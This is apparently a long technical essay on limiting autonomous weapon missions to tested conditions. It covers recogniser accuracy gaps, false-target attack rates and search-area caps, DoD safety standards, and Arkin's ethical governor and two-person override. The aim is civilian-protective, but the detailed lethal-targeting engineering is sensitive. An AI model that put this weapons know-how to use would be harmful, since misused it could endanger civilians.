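Shaya tested the effect of an incomplete library by training a network on 40 vehicle types at a depression angle of 15° and adding images at 60° for only 30 of them. When he tested the network at 60°, its accuracy on the other ten types was 9%, compared with 22% for vehicles when it had been trained on no images at 60°. The network misidentified nearly 90% of the images of these ten types as vehicles it had been trained on at 60°.

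With separate lists, those ten vehicles and the 60° angle would all be approved. A quick trial of the other 30 types at 60° would also have looked reassuring, since the network scored 69% on them. The failure appears only if someone tests the ten missing types at 60°. It is dangerous in a weapon because the network picks a known vehicle when it should give no answer.

Test sets often have gaps of this kind. In the public MSTAR images, vehicles with turned turrets or other moved parts appear only at 30° and 45°, not at 15° or 17°. Liu and colleagues change only one condition in each of their extended tests, so the tests can't show what happens when the scene and the angle change together.

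Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions. Five vehicle variants, four sensor angles, five terrains, four seasons, three light levels and four kinds of weather make 4,800 combinations, not counting smoke or camouflage. Testers of automated driving face the same problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation and calls instead for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the design. Weapon testers could similarly concentrate on the missions that planners request most and leave everything else outside the envelope. They could also treat two conditions as independent, but only if test results support it.

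### Gaps between test points

Suppose testers have good results at depression angles of 30° and 60°, and a mission needs 45°. Shaya's results give little support for allowing the mission just because 45° lies between two angles that tested well. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°. A network trained on the same number of images, split between 30° and 60°, scored 71.3%.

The distance to the nearest training angle mattered far more. Networks mostly scored above 70% at angles they had trained on, but averaged 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Based on this result, Shaya proposes that image analysts measure, for each vehicle type, the gap between the image's angle and the nearest one in the library, and pass the image to a person if the gap is large. A planning tool could apply the same rule before launch, because it can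 calculate the range of viewing angles from the planned flight path.

It isn't clear how large a gap would be acceptable. Shaya had images only every 15°, so he couldn't measure smaller gaps. The standard MSTAR test has a 2° gap and yields scores of 99%, but those scores partly reflect the background.

A more general method has to handle several conditions at once. One option is to draw the smallest shape without dents around all the successful tests, like a rubber band around pins, and allow everything inside. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reject this option because the shape can enclose conditions outside the true domain. If testers had flown at steep angles in bright light and at shallow angles in dim light, the shape would also include medium angles in medium light, which they never tested.

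Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped curve over each data point. In the simplest case, with a single condition x and a test at xᵢ, the curve is

aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2w²)

where w sets how quickly the value falls away from the test. They then combine the curves for all the tests:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − aₙ(x))

A condition counts as inside the domain if a(x) reaches a chosen threshold. With tests at 30° and 45°, a width of 5° and a threshold of 0.7, the software would accept a mission at 33°, where a(x) is about 0.84, but refuse one at 37.5°, halfway between the tests, where a(x) is about 0.54.

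The method also uses failures. If testers know that the system fails under some condition, the software narrows the nearby curves until that condition is clearly outside them. This is a good reason to keep failed trials in the record, since successes alone would leave the curves too wide.

The method would need changes for weapons. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold to limit how often it wrongly excludes a valid condition, but for a weapon the more serious mistake is to allow an invalid one. They also calculate the widths from the spacing of the data. Weapon testers would do better to base them on how fast accuracy falls, so that sparse testing doesn't lead to wide limits. The curves work only for conditions on a scale, such as angle or light. Target types, such as tank and lorry, aren't on a scale, so the tool should require an exact match for them.

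### Conditions that nobody knows in advance

A planning tool has to rely on forecasts of rain, which become less accurate as the time window gets longer. Nets, smoke and decoys are even harder to predict, because an opponent chooses them and has good reason to keep them secret.

A missing value can make the check pass when it shouldn't. In VeriODD, the solver checks whether the rules and the stated situation can both be true. If the description of the parking space leaves out the surface, the solver can fill in a dry one and accept the space. A planning tool that worked this way would pass any mission whose planner had left the weather blank. It should instead look for any value that would put the mission outside the envelope, and treat the mission as outside if it finds one.

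This stricter check would block almost every mission if it were applied to everything, because smoke is always possible. Testers can reduce the problem by including smoke and nets in the trials, and some conditions may turn out not to matter. For the rest, the tool could ask the planner to enter an assumption, such as "no smoke expected", and store it with the mission file, along with who made it. The mission would then be inside the envelope only if the assumption held. Onboard software could also check for problems during flight. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), for example, aims to estimate from radar echoes alone whether changing clutter has degraded a detector.

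### What 22 firings can prove

The number of trials limits how reliable an envelope's error rates can be. The RAF's 2005 evaluation of Brimstone is an unusually clear public example. According to Mulholland, crews fired 22 missiles and 21 hit. The trials covered all three attack modes, stationary and moving targets, and both single missiles and salvos.

The hit rate was 95%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 77% to 99.9%. If the true rate were 77%, crews would still score at least 21 hits out of 22 about one time in 40. The interval assumes that each firing was independent, but missiles in a salvo share the same weather, ground and targets, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

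The uncertainty grows when testers divide the firings by type of attack, as an envelope requires. Three attack modes against stationary or moving targets make six combinations, which leaves fewer than four missiles for each on average. Four hits from four firings give an interval for the hit rate of about 40% to 100%. Mulholland calls the missile "rigorously tested", which may well be fair for an expensive weapon, but 22 firings are too few to set separate limits for each kind of attack.

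Testers need many trials to show that a weapon's hit rate is high, even if it never misses. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%, they need 29 hits without a miss. They need 59 for a rate above 95% and 299 for a rate above 99%. Running 59 trials for each of the 4,800 combinations described earlier would require more than 280,000 trials.

The Brimstone trials also provide little evidence about false targets. Hits on prepared targets show that a missile can find a vehicle when one is present. Mulholland doesn't mention any tractors or buses on the range, and if there were none, the missiles could not have attacked one by mistake. A missile that hit 95% of prepared targets could still have almost any rate of false attacks in a place with civilian traffic.

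Firing more missiles to fill this gap would be expensive. Jacques recommends captive flights, in which an aircraft carries the seeker over the ground and testers record what it would have attacked. The seeker can view many objects from many sides in one flight. To be 95% confident that the false attack rate is below 0.01 per square kilometre, testers would need to search 300 km² without recording a false attack. The result would hold only for that target type and similar ground.

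Extra images don't help much if they show the same thing again. The public MSTAR set has 429 images of the BTR-70, a troop carrier, at two depression angles, and all of them show the same vehicle. A recogniser that did well on those images might have learned the dents and fittings of that one vehicle. The set has only one example for eight of its ten vehicle types. An envelope should therefore state how many different vehicles and sites the testers used, as well as the number of images.

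### When the model changes

These results apply only to the trained model that was tested. Shaya and Liu's team each trained a ConvNeXt network and SARATR-X on the same simple scenes and tested them on the same complex ones, but used different training settings. Liu's team measured 16.5% for ConvNeXt and 19.5% for SARATR-X, while Shaya measured 22.8% and 16.8%, reversing the order. Two models with the same name and training images can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, which an envelope is supposed to guard against.

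The envelope should contain a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if any part of the file changes. A version number is too weak a safeguard because someone may forget to update it. The fingerprint should also cover the confidence threshold for an attack and the software that prepares the sensor's images, because changing either can alter the error rates. If the weapon's fingerprint differs from the one in the envelope, the planning tool should treat the envelope as expired.

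When entries expire, testers do not necessarily have to repeat every test. If they have kept the sensor recordings from earlier captive flights, they can run the new model on them in hours and restore every entry where it still performs well enough. Live firings take longer to repeat, but they also test guidance and the warhead, which retraining does not change.

The stored recordings are useful only if the developers have never trained on them, because otherwise the new model may have memorised the answers. The developers of a model that soldiers retrain in the field may be tempted to use every recording they can get. The MSTAR programme had regular independent evaluations for similar reasons, and *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) lists the need for independence among the programme's main lessons. A separate test team could hold the recordings and return only the scores,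 but developers who submit enough versions can gradually fit a model even to a hidden test. The team would therefore have to add new recordings from time to time, especially when the enemy changes its camouflage.

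## Checking a search area and time window against the error rate

A mission can meet every condition in a validity envelope and still be too risky, because a weapon that searches more ground meets more objects it might mistake for a target. A recogniser that would attack one false target per 1,000 km² on average, in conditions that testers approved, has about a 0.5% chance of a false attack over 5 km² and a 39% chance over 500 km². The planning tool therefore has to limit the size of the search as well as the conditions.

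### The largest area for an accepted risk

Jacques, who taught at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, calls this rate the false target attack rate, α. It is the product of two numbers:

α = η × q

where η is the number of false targets per square kilometre and q is the chance that the recogniser attacks one it meets. If there are two false targets per square kilometre and the recogniser attacks one in 200 of them, α is 0.01 per km².

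Jacques assumes that the false targets lie at random, with the same average density everywhere. Suppose the weapon searches an area A, which we divide into n small pieces. The chance of a false attack in each piece is about αA/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − αA/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

P(no false attack) = exp(−αA)

If commanders accept a risk p of a false attack, the tool needs 1 − exp(−αA) to be no more than p. Rearranging gives the largest area it can allow:

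A = −ln(1 − p) / α

In an invented example, a planner wants to search 50 km² and commanders accept a 5% risk of a false attack. If the false attack rate, α, is 0.001 per km², the risk is at most 4.9%, just within the limit. If α is 0.01 per km², the risk is up to 39%, and the 5% limit allows a search of only 5.1 km². A weapon that sweeps 50 km² an hour would cover that area in about six minutes.

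Some designs search much faster. The US Air Force's programme office for LOCAAS, a small search munition planned in the 1990s, asked in its *Supplemental Information Annex* for a weapon that could search more than 50 km² at 4 km² a minute. With α at 0.01, the weapon would reach a 5% cap in under 80 seconds. To search the full 50 km² within that cap, it would need an α of about 0.001. The error rate the Air Force required is in a classified annex, and the programme was later cancelled, according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*.

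The formula also shows how much testing a large search area requires. The 300 km² of error-free test flights that show α is below 0.01 would support a search of only 5.1 km² under a 5% cap. To support 50 km², testers would need about 2,900 km² without a false attack. With a 5% cap and 95% confidence, the test area must be about 58 times the largest search area the tool allows.

A cap on each mission's risk doesn't limit the total risk across missions. Twenty missions that each just meet a 5% cap would produce about one false attack on average. Ten neighbouring searches of 5 km² each would all pass when α is 0.01, although together they carry the same risk as the 50 km² search that the tool rejected. The tool should therefore add up the risk of related missions.

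### Why these figures are upper bounds

The real risk is usually lower for a weapon that destroys itself in its first attack. If it attacks a real target early in the search, it never reaches the rest of the ground. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, give the exact chance for an area with one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. In Jacques's notation, it is

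P(false attack) = 1 − P(target attack) − (1 − r) × exp(−αA)

where r is the chance that the recogniser correctly reports the target when it meets it. The last term is the chance that the weapon attacks nothing. The chance that it attacks the target is

P(target attack) = r × (1 − exp(−αA)) / (αA)

With r at 80%, α at 0.01 and an area of 50 km², the chance of a false attack is 25%, compared with the upper bound of 39%.

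A planning tool should still use the upper bound. The lower figure applies only if there is a real target in the area, and planners are sometimes wrong about that. If the tanks left an hour ago, no valid target is left to end the search early, and the risk is the full 39%.

### Local data on false targets

Jacques stresses that α depends on the terrain and the type of target as well as the recogniser. A weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will have a much lower α than one looking for a command van around a highway junction, where many more things resemble the target.

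An envelope entry that gives one rate for "farmland" is a problem because two farming districts may have the same crops and land-cover code but very different numbers of tractors. Testers would do better to record q, the chance of an attack on each object, so that the planning tool can multiply it by a local count. Jacques recommends a similar method for simulations, in which analysts use estimates of q from captive flights and vary the densities to suit the terrain.

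His full formula treats each kind of object separately:

α = η₁q₁ + η₂q₂ + …

A single error rate gives an attack on a rock the same weight as an attack on a bus. The LOCAAS annex defines a false target as anything outside the set of targets being tested, including trees, civilian vehicles and military vehicles that would be valid targets on another mission. With a separate rate for each kind of false target, the tool could apply a stricter cap to the mistakes that kill civilians. For example, if civilian vehicles account for 0.0002 false attacks per km², a 1% cap on the chance of attacking one would allow a search area of about 50 km².

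The local counts are harder to get. The LOCAAS programme office wanted its contractors to specify the density and type of clutter statistically for each kind of mission in Southwest Asia, North East Asia and Eastern Europe. Those statistics may be enough to compare designs, but a planner needs figures for the specific area the weapon will search.

The US Navy had the same difficulty finding mines. Sonar picks up debris and small features on the seabed that look like mines, and their density affects how long a search takes. The National Research Council's *Offshore Countermine Warfare* (2001) reports that this density was "not well known in many locales". The Navy had built planning software to hold such data but expected the database to remain sparse for a long time, partly because few ships could collect it. The density also varied with the sonar's resolution and processing software. A count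 of objects that confuse one recogniser may likewise be wrong for another, or for the same one after retraining.

There is a precedent for collecting local data on land. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced, required regional commands to set priorities for population density tables, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory helped supply. Analysts used the tables to estimate casualties from planned strikes. A similar system could cover false targets such as tractors and vans, but these move around more than homes do. Fighting also changes where people drive, so a peacetime traffic survey would not predict a column of families leaving a town.

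If the true density is ten times the tool's figure, a mission that the tool approves at a 5% risk of a false attack has a risk of up to 40%. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, recommends overestimating the number of false targets when that number is uncertain, since this keeps the risk below the cap. For a planning tool, that means using a high estimate where data are sparse and treating an area with no data as outside the envelope.

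### Places with many false targets

False targets aren't spread randomly, because people park vehicles in yards and build sheds beside roads. An average over a whole district can therefore be badly wrong for the part a planner selects.

Suppose a 50 km² district has an average α of 0.001. One square kilometre is a village, where α is 0.04, and the rest is fields, where α is 0.0002. Using the average, the tool would calculate a 0.5% risk for any search of 5 km². If the 5 km² includes the village, the risk is about 4%, eight times as high.

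The tool can avoid this by dividing the map into small squares, multiplying the area of each square by its own rate and adding the results. In this example, it could also show the planner that removing the village from the search area would cut the risk for the whole district from 4.9% to 1%. That would be more useful than a message saying only that the area is too large.

Simulations provide little evidence about how well the random pattern matches the distribution of false targets on real ground. Jacques's formulas agreed with his simulations to within 6%, and Rosario reports close agreement in a separate simulation at the same institute. But both simulations also placed the false targets at random, so they confirm the algebra but can't show how objects such as tractors are distributed around a village.

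### How traffic links the time window to the risk

A longer time window lets a weapon search more ground, and the time of day affects how many vehicles it will meet. Kish and colleagues allow for this by letting the density of false targets change during the flight. A planning tool could do the same by dividing the window into short periods and adding up α × A across them.

The invented figures below are for a weapon that searches 50 km² in an hour and attacks one in 200 of the civilian vehicles it meets.

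| Hour of search | Vehicles per km² | α per km² | Highest chance of a false attack | Largest area under a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 4 am | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2.5% | 103 km² |
| 11 am to noon | 0.6 | 0.003 | 14% | 17 km² |
| 8 am to 9 am | 2 | 0.01 | 39% | 5.1 km² |

The search at 3 am appears safest, but this holds only if testers have shown that the recogniser makes no more mistakes in the dark. A planner who moves a mission to the night to avoid traffic may take it outside the light conditions in which the recogniser was validated, so the tool has to check both traffic and light.

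If the time window runs from 3 am to 9 am and the weapon needs only an hour to search, a late launch could move the whole search into the morning rush. Averaging the risk over the six hours would hide this increase. The tool should calculate the risk for the busiest hour in the window, or make the planner choose a shorter window.

Moving traffic also increases the risk of a false attack when a weapon waits in one place. Suppose a road carries 300 vehicles an hour at 60 km/h, which puts about five vehicles on each kilometre at any moment. A weapon that checks one kilometre once, with the same one-in-200 chance of attacking each vehicle, has about a 2.5% chance of a false attack. If it watches that kilometre for an hour, 300 different vehicles pass and the chance rises to 78%. A tool that multiplied density by map area would miss nearly all of this risk, so for roads it also needs a count of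 the vehicles that pass during the time window.

### When weapons repeat a mistake

In these formulas, A is the total area the weapon sweeps, counting repeat passes, which may be much larger than the box on the planner's map. A weapon that sweeps 50 km² an hour for two and a half hours covers 125 km², even if it stays inside a 10 km² box. With α at 0.001, the risk is up to 12%, but using the area of the box for A would give only 1%.

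The real figure depends on how much changes between passes. A recogniser that does not flag a parked tractor once will probably not flag it again from the same angle in the same light, so later passes may add little risk if nothing changes. But the sun moves, the weapon may approach from another side, and new vehicles may arrive. Counting every pass in full gives a safe upper bound.

Several weapons can also make the same mistake, as Jacques shows with three kinds of object that resemble a target:

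| Kind of object | Share of all false targets | Chance that a weapon reports it as a target |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 5% |
| Second | 10% | 10% |
| Third | 30% | 20% |

If the kind of object is unknown, a weapon that encounters one of these objects has a 10% chance of reporting it as a target. If one weapon has already made that mistake, the object is more likely to be of the third kind, and a second weapon has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake. If the first weapon correctly rejected the object, the second has a 9.5% chance of reporting it as a target.

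These errors are linked only through the kind of object. The link may be far stronger when two weapons use the same trained model, fly the same path and receive almost the same image. Jacques recommends sending weapons along different paths to weaken this link.

This affects how much a planning tool should lower the error rate for proposed weapons that would attack only after another weapon had confirmed the target. In Jacques's example, confirmation would cut the chance of a mistaken report from 10% to 1% if the two weapons' errors were independent, or to 1.45% with the link he describes. If both weapons always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 10%. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found in simulations that confirmation greatly reduced false attacks, though the weapons also destroyed fewer targets when α was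 below 0.005. A planning tool should use the lower rate only if testers have measured it with pairs of weapons viewing the same objects.

Linked errors can also lower the chance of any false attack without lowering the expected number. Suppose six weapons each search a separate 50 km² with α at 0.001. The chance that at least one makes a false attack is up to 26%. If all six fly the same path and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 4.9%, but all six may strike the same bus. The expected number of false attacks is at most 0.3 in both cases. A cap on probability alone would favour the second plan, so the tool should also limit the expected number.

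This suggests a simpler rule for the search area. However the objects lie and however closely the errors are linked, the chance of at least one false attack can't be greater than the expected number, αA. The tool could therefore allow

A = p / α

With a 5% cap and α at 0.01, this rule gives a limit of 5.0 km² instead of 5.1 km². The limit is slightly smaller, but it doesn't depend on assuming random scatter or independent errors. For several weapons, the tool would add up the areas they sweep. The rule still requires α to be right for the ground and hours in question, and no formula can correct for a bad count of false targets.

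### What a cap costs the mission

Armed forces have their own reason to limit false attacks, because each one wastes a weapon. Jacques notes that earlier analyses found that the false target attack rate affects how often these weapons succeed more than any other factor. But Kish and colleagues calculate the drawback of capping false attacks.

In their first example, a weapon searches for one target in an area with about 25 false targets. They control the risk through the recogniser's threshold, which is how sure it must be before it attacks. A stricter threshold prevents some false attacks but also makes the weapon miss more real targets. The results for the best fixed thresholds are:

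| | No cap | False attacks capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the real target | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| Attacks a false target | 31.8% | 20% |
| Attacks nothing | 14.7% | 31.7% |

The cap prevents more than a third of the false attacks and loses about a tenth of the attacks on the real target. The loss is fairly small because a weapon that passes over a false target may still find the real one.

Kish and colleagues leave the size of the cap to "the designer or mission planner". A risk of one in five would be hard to defend anywhere near civilians, but stricter caps reduce the chance of attacking the real target far more. According to their equations, a 5% cap would cut that chance to about 18%. These figures depend on an invented recogniser and an unusually cluttered area. With a better recogniser or less clutter, the same cap would reduce the chance by less.

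A planning tool that limits the search area leaves the threshold unchanged. In the same example, the area would have to shrink to about two-fifths of its original size to meet the 20% cap, and the chance of attacking the real target would fall to about 27%. A stricter threshold would reduce that chance much less, but the tool could offer one only if testers had measured the recogniser at that setting.

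Reducing the area lowers the chance of attacking the real target much less when planners know roughly where the target is. In another of Kish and colleagues' examples, the target is probably near the centre of a circle, but the weapon searches out to ten times the standard deviation of the target's position. Without a cap, it attacks the real target 61.5% of the time and a false target 38.5% of the time. With a 20% cap and a fixed threshold, the chance of attacking the real target falls to 5.7%, because the threshold must be strict enough to prevent mistakes across a huge area where the target almost certainly isn't.

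A circle with a radius of three standard deviations would still contain the target about 99% of the time, with only 9% of the area. A tool that made the planner shrink the circle would exclude most of the false targets and barely reduce the chance of finding the real one. A planner who knows only that the target is somewhere in a large district cannot shrink the area as easily, and has the strongest reason to object when the software rejects the plan.

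## Choosing what the tool does with a mission outside the limits

The tool can refuse a mission outside the limits, hold it for someone with authority, or give a warning. The best response depends partly on why the mission failed the check, so the check has to report the reason as well as the result.

### The check, step by step

The tool first checks the fingerprint of the weapon's recognition software, and stops if it doesn't match the one in the validity envelope. Otherwise it continues as follows:

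1. The tool collects the mission's values from the planner's settings, maps, forecasts and intelligence reports.
2. It divides the area into small squares and the window into short periods, because a mission can be mostly inside the envelope and still cross its edge.
3. For each square and period, it looks for an envelope entry that covers all the conditions together.
4. It adds up the risk of a false attack and compares the total with the cap.
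5. It sorts the mission as inside, outside or unknown, and responds.

A square and period are inside if the mission meets every condition in at least one entry. They are outside if the mission is known to break at least one condition in every entry. For example, if every entry requires daylight, a midnight mission is outside, and nobody needs to find out whether there is smoke. If neither rule applies, the square and period are unknown, because an entry might still fit, depending on a value the tool doesn't have. If any square is outside, the whole mission is outside.

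A mission may be outside the limits because testers tried its conditions and found that the recogniser did badly, or because they never tried them. The tool should report these cases separately, since there is evidence that the mission would go wrong in the first case but no evidence either way in the second.

The check follows fixed rules, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a learned recogniser. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends "deterministic checkpoints" for a similar reason. At these checkpoints, a person or predictable software reviews what a less predictable system is about to do.

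### Four responses

A hard limit, which the planner can't lift, works even if the planner is tired, rushed or under pressure from a superior. But it relies completely on the envelope, so a planner with better information can't act on that information.

An overridable limit leaves the decision to an authorised person, who may know more about what is at stake and will have to answer for the choice. It makes most sense when tests leave real doubt about how the recogniser would perform. However, consulting that person takes time, and they may be out of reach.

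The tool could instead show a warning and require the planner to enter a written reason before going ahead, which other people can read later. This still works when nobody senior is available, but no second person looks at the mission before launch.

A plain warning takes a few seconds to read and dismiss. It suits conditions that have little effect on the recogniser, or data that are often wrong. A tool that blocked missions because of an unreliable map would stop many that were within the limits.

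US guidance supports both warning and refusal. One precept in the Department of Defense guide is that operators should be "made aware" when they use a system in an environment that doesn't match its design, which a plain warning would satisfy. Under another, a system should recognise an invalid command, reject it, report it and fall back on a predefined action, which is close to a hard limit. The guide defines valid commands as those a system is allowed or able to perform under its predefined rules, so whether the second precept covers a mission outside the limits depends on whether the military makes the validity envelope one of those rules.

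A tool can respond differently to different conditions. A known failure is a good candidate for a hard limit, and an untested condition close to a tested one is a better candidate for an overridable limit.

### When the tool doesn't know

The tool should handle unknown conditions separately because someone can often find out what they are. If the tool has no recent map of the area or only an old forecast, it should block the file and identify the missing information. The planner can then get a new forecast or ask for a reconnaissance flight. An override would be wrong here because the commander would be accepting a risk when a phone call might provide the missing information.

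The Department of Defense guide has a precept that people should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. The precept is about the state of the machine, such as whether its weapon is armed, but the same reasoning applies to a mission. Wrongly assuming that the conditions are fine could kill someone, while the opposite mistake usually causes a delay.

Some unknowns remain until launch. For weather, the tool can at least work out how much uncertainty the cap allows. Suppose there is a chance f of fog, which is outside the envelope. If the risk of a false attack is R₁ in clear air and R₂ in fog, the total risk is

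R = (1 − f) × R₁ + f × R₂

If nobody has tested the recogniser in fog, the only safe value for R₂ is 1, meaning that a false attack is certain. With R₁ at 4% and a cap of 5%, the tool could then allow only about a 1% chance of fog. Fourteen test flights in fog, each as long as the mission and without a false attack, would show with 95% confidence that R₂ is no more than 20%. The tool could then allow about a 6% chance of fog. Testing in bad conditions can therefore raise the allowed chance of meeting them, even if the recogniser doesn't do well enough there to extend the envelope.

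This calculation doesn't work for smoke, nets or decoys. A forecaster can estimate the chance of fog, but an enemy who learns that smoke confuses the recogniser will use more of it. Any probability a planner typed in would be a guess. If intelligence staff have looked for these countermeasures and found no sign of them, a recorded assumption seems reasonable. If nobody has looked, or there are signs of them, the tool should hold the mission for an authorised person.

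### The engineering case for refusal

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the US military's standard method for finding hazards in its equipment and reducing them. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to follow it. The standard lists five ways to deal with a hazard, starting with the most effective:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
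2. Change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices. Features generally interrupt the chain of events that leads to an accident.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Developers should move down the list only when the higher options aren't feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. For a weapon that might attack the wrong vehicle, leaving an untested class out of its library would be near the top. A hard limit fits the third level because it interrupts the chain of events before launch. A plain warning belongs to the fourth, and an instruction in a manual to the fifth. An overridable limit works like an engineered feature until someone lifts it, after which safety depends on that person's judgement. These placements are a matter of interpretation, since the list covers equipment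 design, not what a planner does on a particular day.

The standard rates any hazard that could cause a death as "catastrophic", its highest category. For the top two categories, developers should avoid relying on the fifth level alone. This counts against a system whose sole safeguard is an order to use the weapon only in tested conditions, but it doesn't rule out a warning.

The risk caps in the previous section look high by this standard. They allowed a false attack in 1% or 5% of missions, whereas an "improbable" accident generally has a chance below one in a million. A catastrophic hazard that is more likely than improbable gets a risk level of "serious" or "high", and a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts the risk. The standard doesn't require refusal, because someone can still accept the risk.

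The standard's coverage of civilians near a target used to be less clear. Its definition of a mishap included any unintentional death, but its foreword referred to protecting personnel. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a revision issued on 27 September 2023 added civilian harm to the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements. The Pentagon plan behind the revision called for features such as aborting an attack after launch and making the warhead safe, but those examples don't include limits in planning software.

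The standard may change again. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a full revision still needed approval. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the 2023 version as current.

The standard leaves several decisions to judgement. Developers decide what is feasible, and they reduce risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". They could argue that a hard limit would block too many useful missions and choose a warning instead. The military can also approve different risk tables. When there are no figures for how often an accident happens, developers choose between descriptions such as "likely to occur sometime" and "unlikely, but possible", which is little more than a guess for a recogniser in untested conditions.

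But the Department of Defense standard also requires developers to check that each safety measure works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Developers should therefore have to show that planners act on a warning, if they choose one, or that a hard limit blocks the right missions, because a badly set limit may do worse than a good warning despite the general ranking.

### Arkin's governor and advisor

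The nearest research prototype comes from Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which designed two kinds of check for armed robots. The ethical governor works during the mission and withholds fire if an attack would break a rule. The responsibility advisor works mainly before the mission and shows operators what they are taking responsibility for. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the advisor and how it fits with the governor.

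The governor applies prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission, and obligations, which come from the orders alone. It permits an attack only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. The group built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone, using invented figures for the effects of the drone's weapons. In one simulation, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property.

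The simulations assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately, which is the assumption a validity envelope is meant to test. If the recogniser labelled a bus as a troop carrier, the governor could correctly apply a rule against attacking civilians and still let the drone attack the bus.

The advisor is more like a planning tool. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator logs in, and the software checks their authorisation and the date of their training.
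2. They choose a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. They read and accept each obligation, along with related cases from the news.
4. They do the same for any prohibition that has changed since their training.
5. They type their name to accept responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues had built only part of this. They used a stand-in server for the military network that would check the operator's details. In the only trial they report, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user and planned two missions based on real events, including the one at the cemetery. The software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The trial couldn't show whether real operators would read them or make better decisions as a result, and the group said experiments on this were continuing.

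In their design, an operator can override the governor and permit a blocked attack only if two people authorise it separately, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off. The software then notifies higher authorities, and the design also calls for a report to military lawyers and international authorities. Even with these safeguards, the group thought it might be wise to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could err only by not firing.

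A single operator can stop an attack at once, without explanation. A planning tool could likewise let any planner shrink a search area or shorten a time window freely, but require a second person for any mission that exceeds the tested limits.

The prototype's way of combining the operator's and governor's decisions would be a poor model for a planning tool, because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and the governor then withdraws its own permission, the logic, taken literally, would permit the attack. The two-person rule might prevent this, but a planning tool can avoid the problem by tying each override to one named limit in one version of a mission, so that the override lapses if the planner edits the mission.

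Arkin and colleagues also respond to objections that predate the advisor. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because someone must be responsible for a war crime, and it would be unjust to blame a commander for what the machine did. Peter Asaro raised a similar concern. Arkin's group answers that responsibility becomes clear if people explicitly accept it at each step. This makes it easier to find out who signed, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, who questioned whether blaming that person would be fair.

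Andreas Matthias argued that operators can't predict what a learning machine will do and so lack the control needed to justify holding them responsible. The group replied that people can inspect its written ethical rules and that the robot doesn't change them during a mission. That is a good answer for the rules, but not for a learned recogniser, which nobody can inspect in the same way. A validity envelope helps a little, because an operator who stays inside it can point to measured error rates, and one who overrides it has been told that no error rates have been measured outside it.

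### One mission, four responses

In an invented example, testers have validated a weapon for use against tanks and tracked troop carriers, in daylight and open country. A planner wants it to attack military lorries near a road junction at dusk. Sunset is at 7.30 pm. The table shows the result of the check.

| Condition | Planner's request | Validity envelope | Result | Can the planner fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
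| Target class | Military lorries | Tanks and tracked troop carriers | Outside | Only by choosing another class |
| Search area | 12 km², including the junction and nearby houses | Open farmland, no buildings within 200 m | Outside | Yes, by cutting out 2 km² |
| Time window | 7 pm to 8 pm | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Outside | Yes, by searching from 5 pm to 6 pm |
| Visibility | 8 km forecast | Over 5 km | Inside | No change needed |
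| Smoke and nets | No report | None | Unknown | Perhaps, by asking intelligence staff |

Bringing one setting within the limits can make another condition worse. A mission moved from dusk to 5 pm may encounter more traffic, so the tool has to recalculate the risk. If the weapon sweeps 40 km² in the hour, counting repeat passes, and the false attack rate is 0.001 per km², the risk of a false attack is at most 4%, which is within a 5% cap. If the extra traffic doubled the rate, the planner would have to cut the search to about 37 minutes.

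The narrowed mission passes if intelligence staff find no sign of smoke or nets, but it may be useless because it targets tanks in fields, and the planner wanted to target lorries on a road. Changing the area or the time can't make up for the missing tests on lorries.

With a hard limit, the tool lists the three failed settings and produces no file. People driving civilian lorries home through the junction are safe from this weapon. The unit has to let the military lorries pass, even if they are carrying ammunition, or attack them some other way. A drone whose operator approves each strike might be safer for civilians, but shelling the junction could be more dangerous for them.

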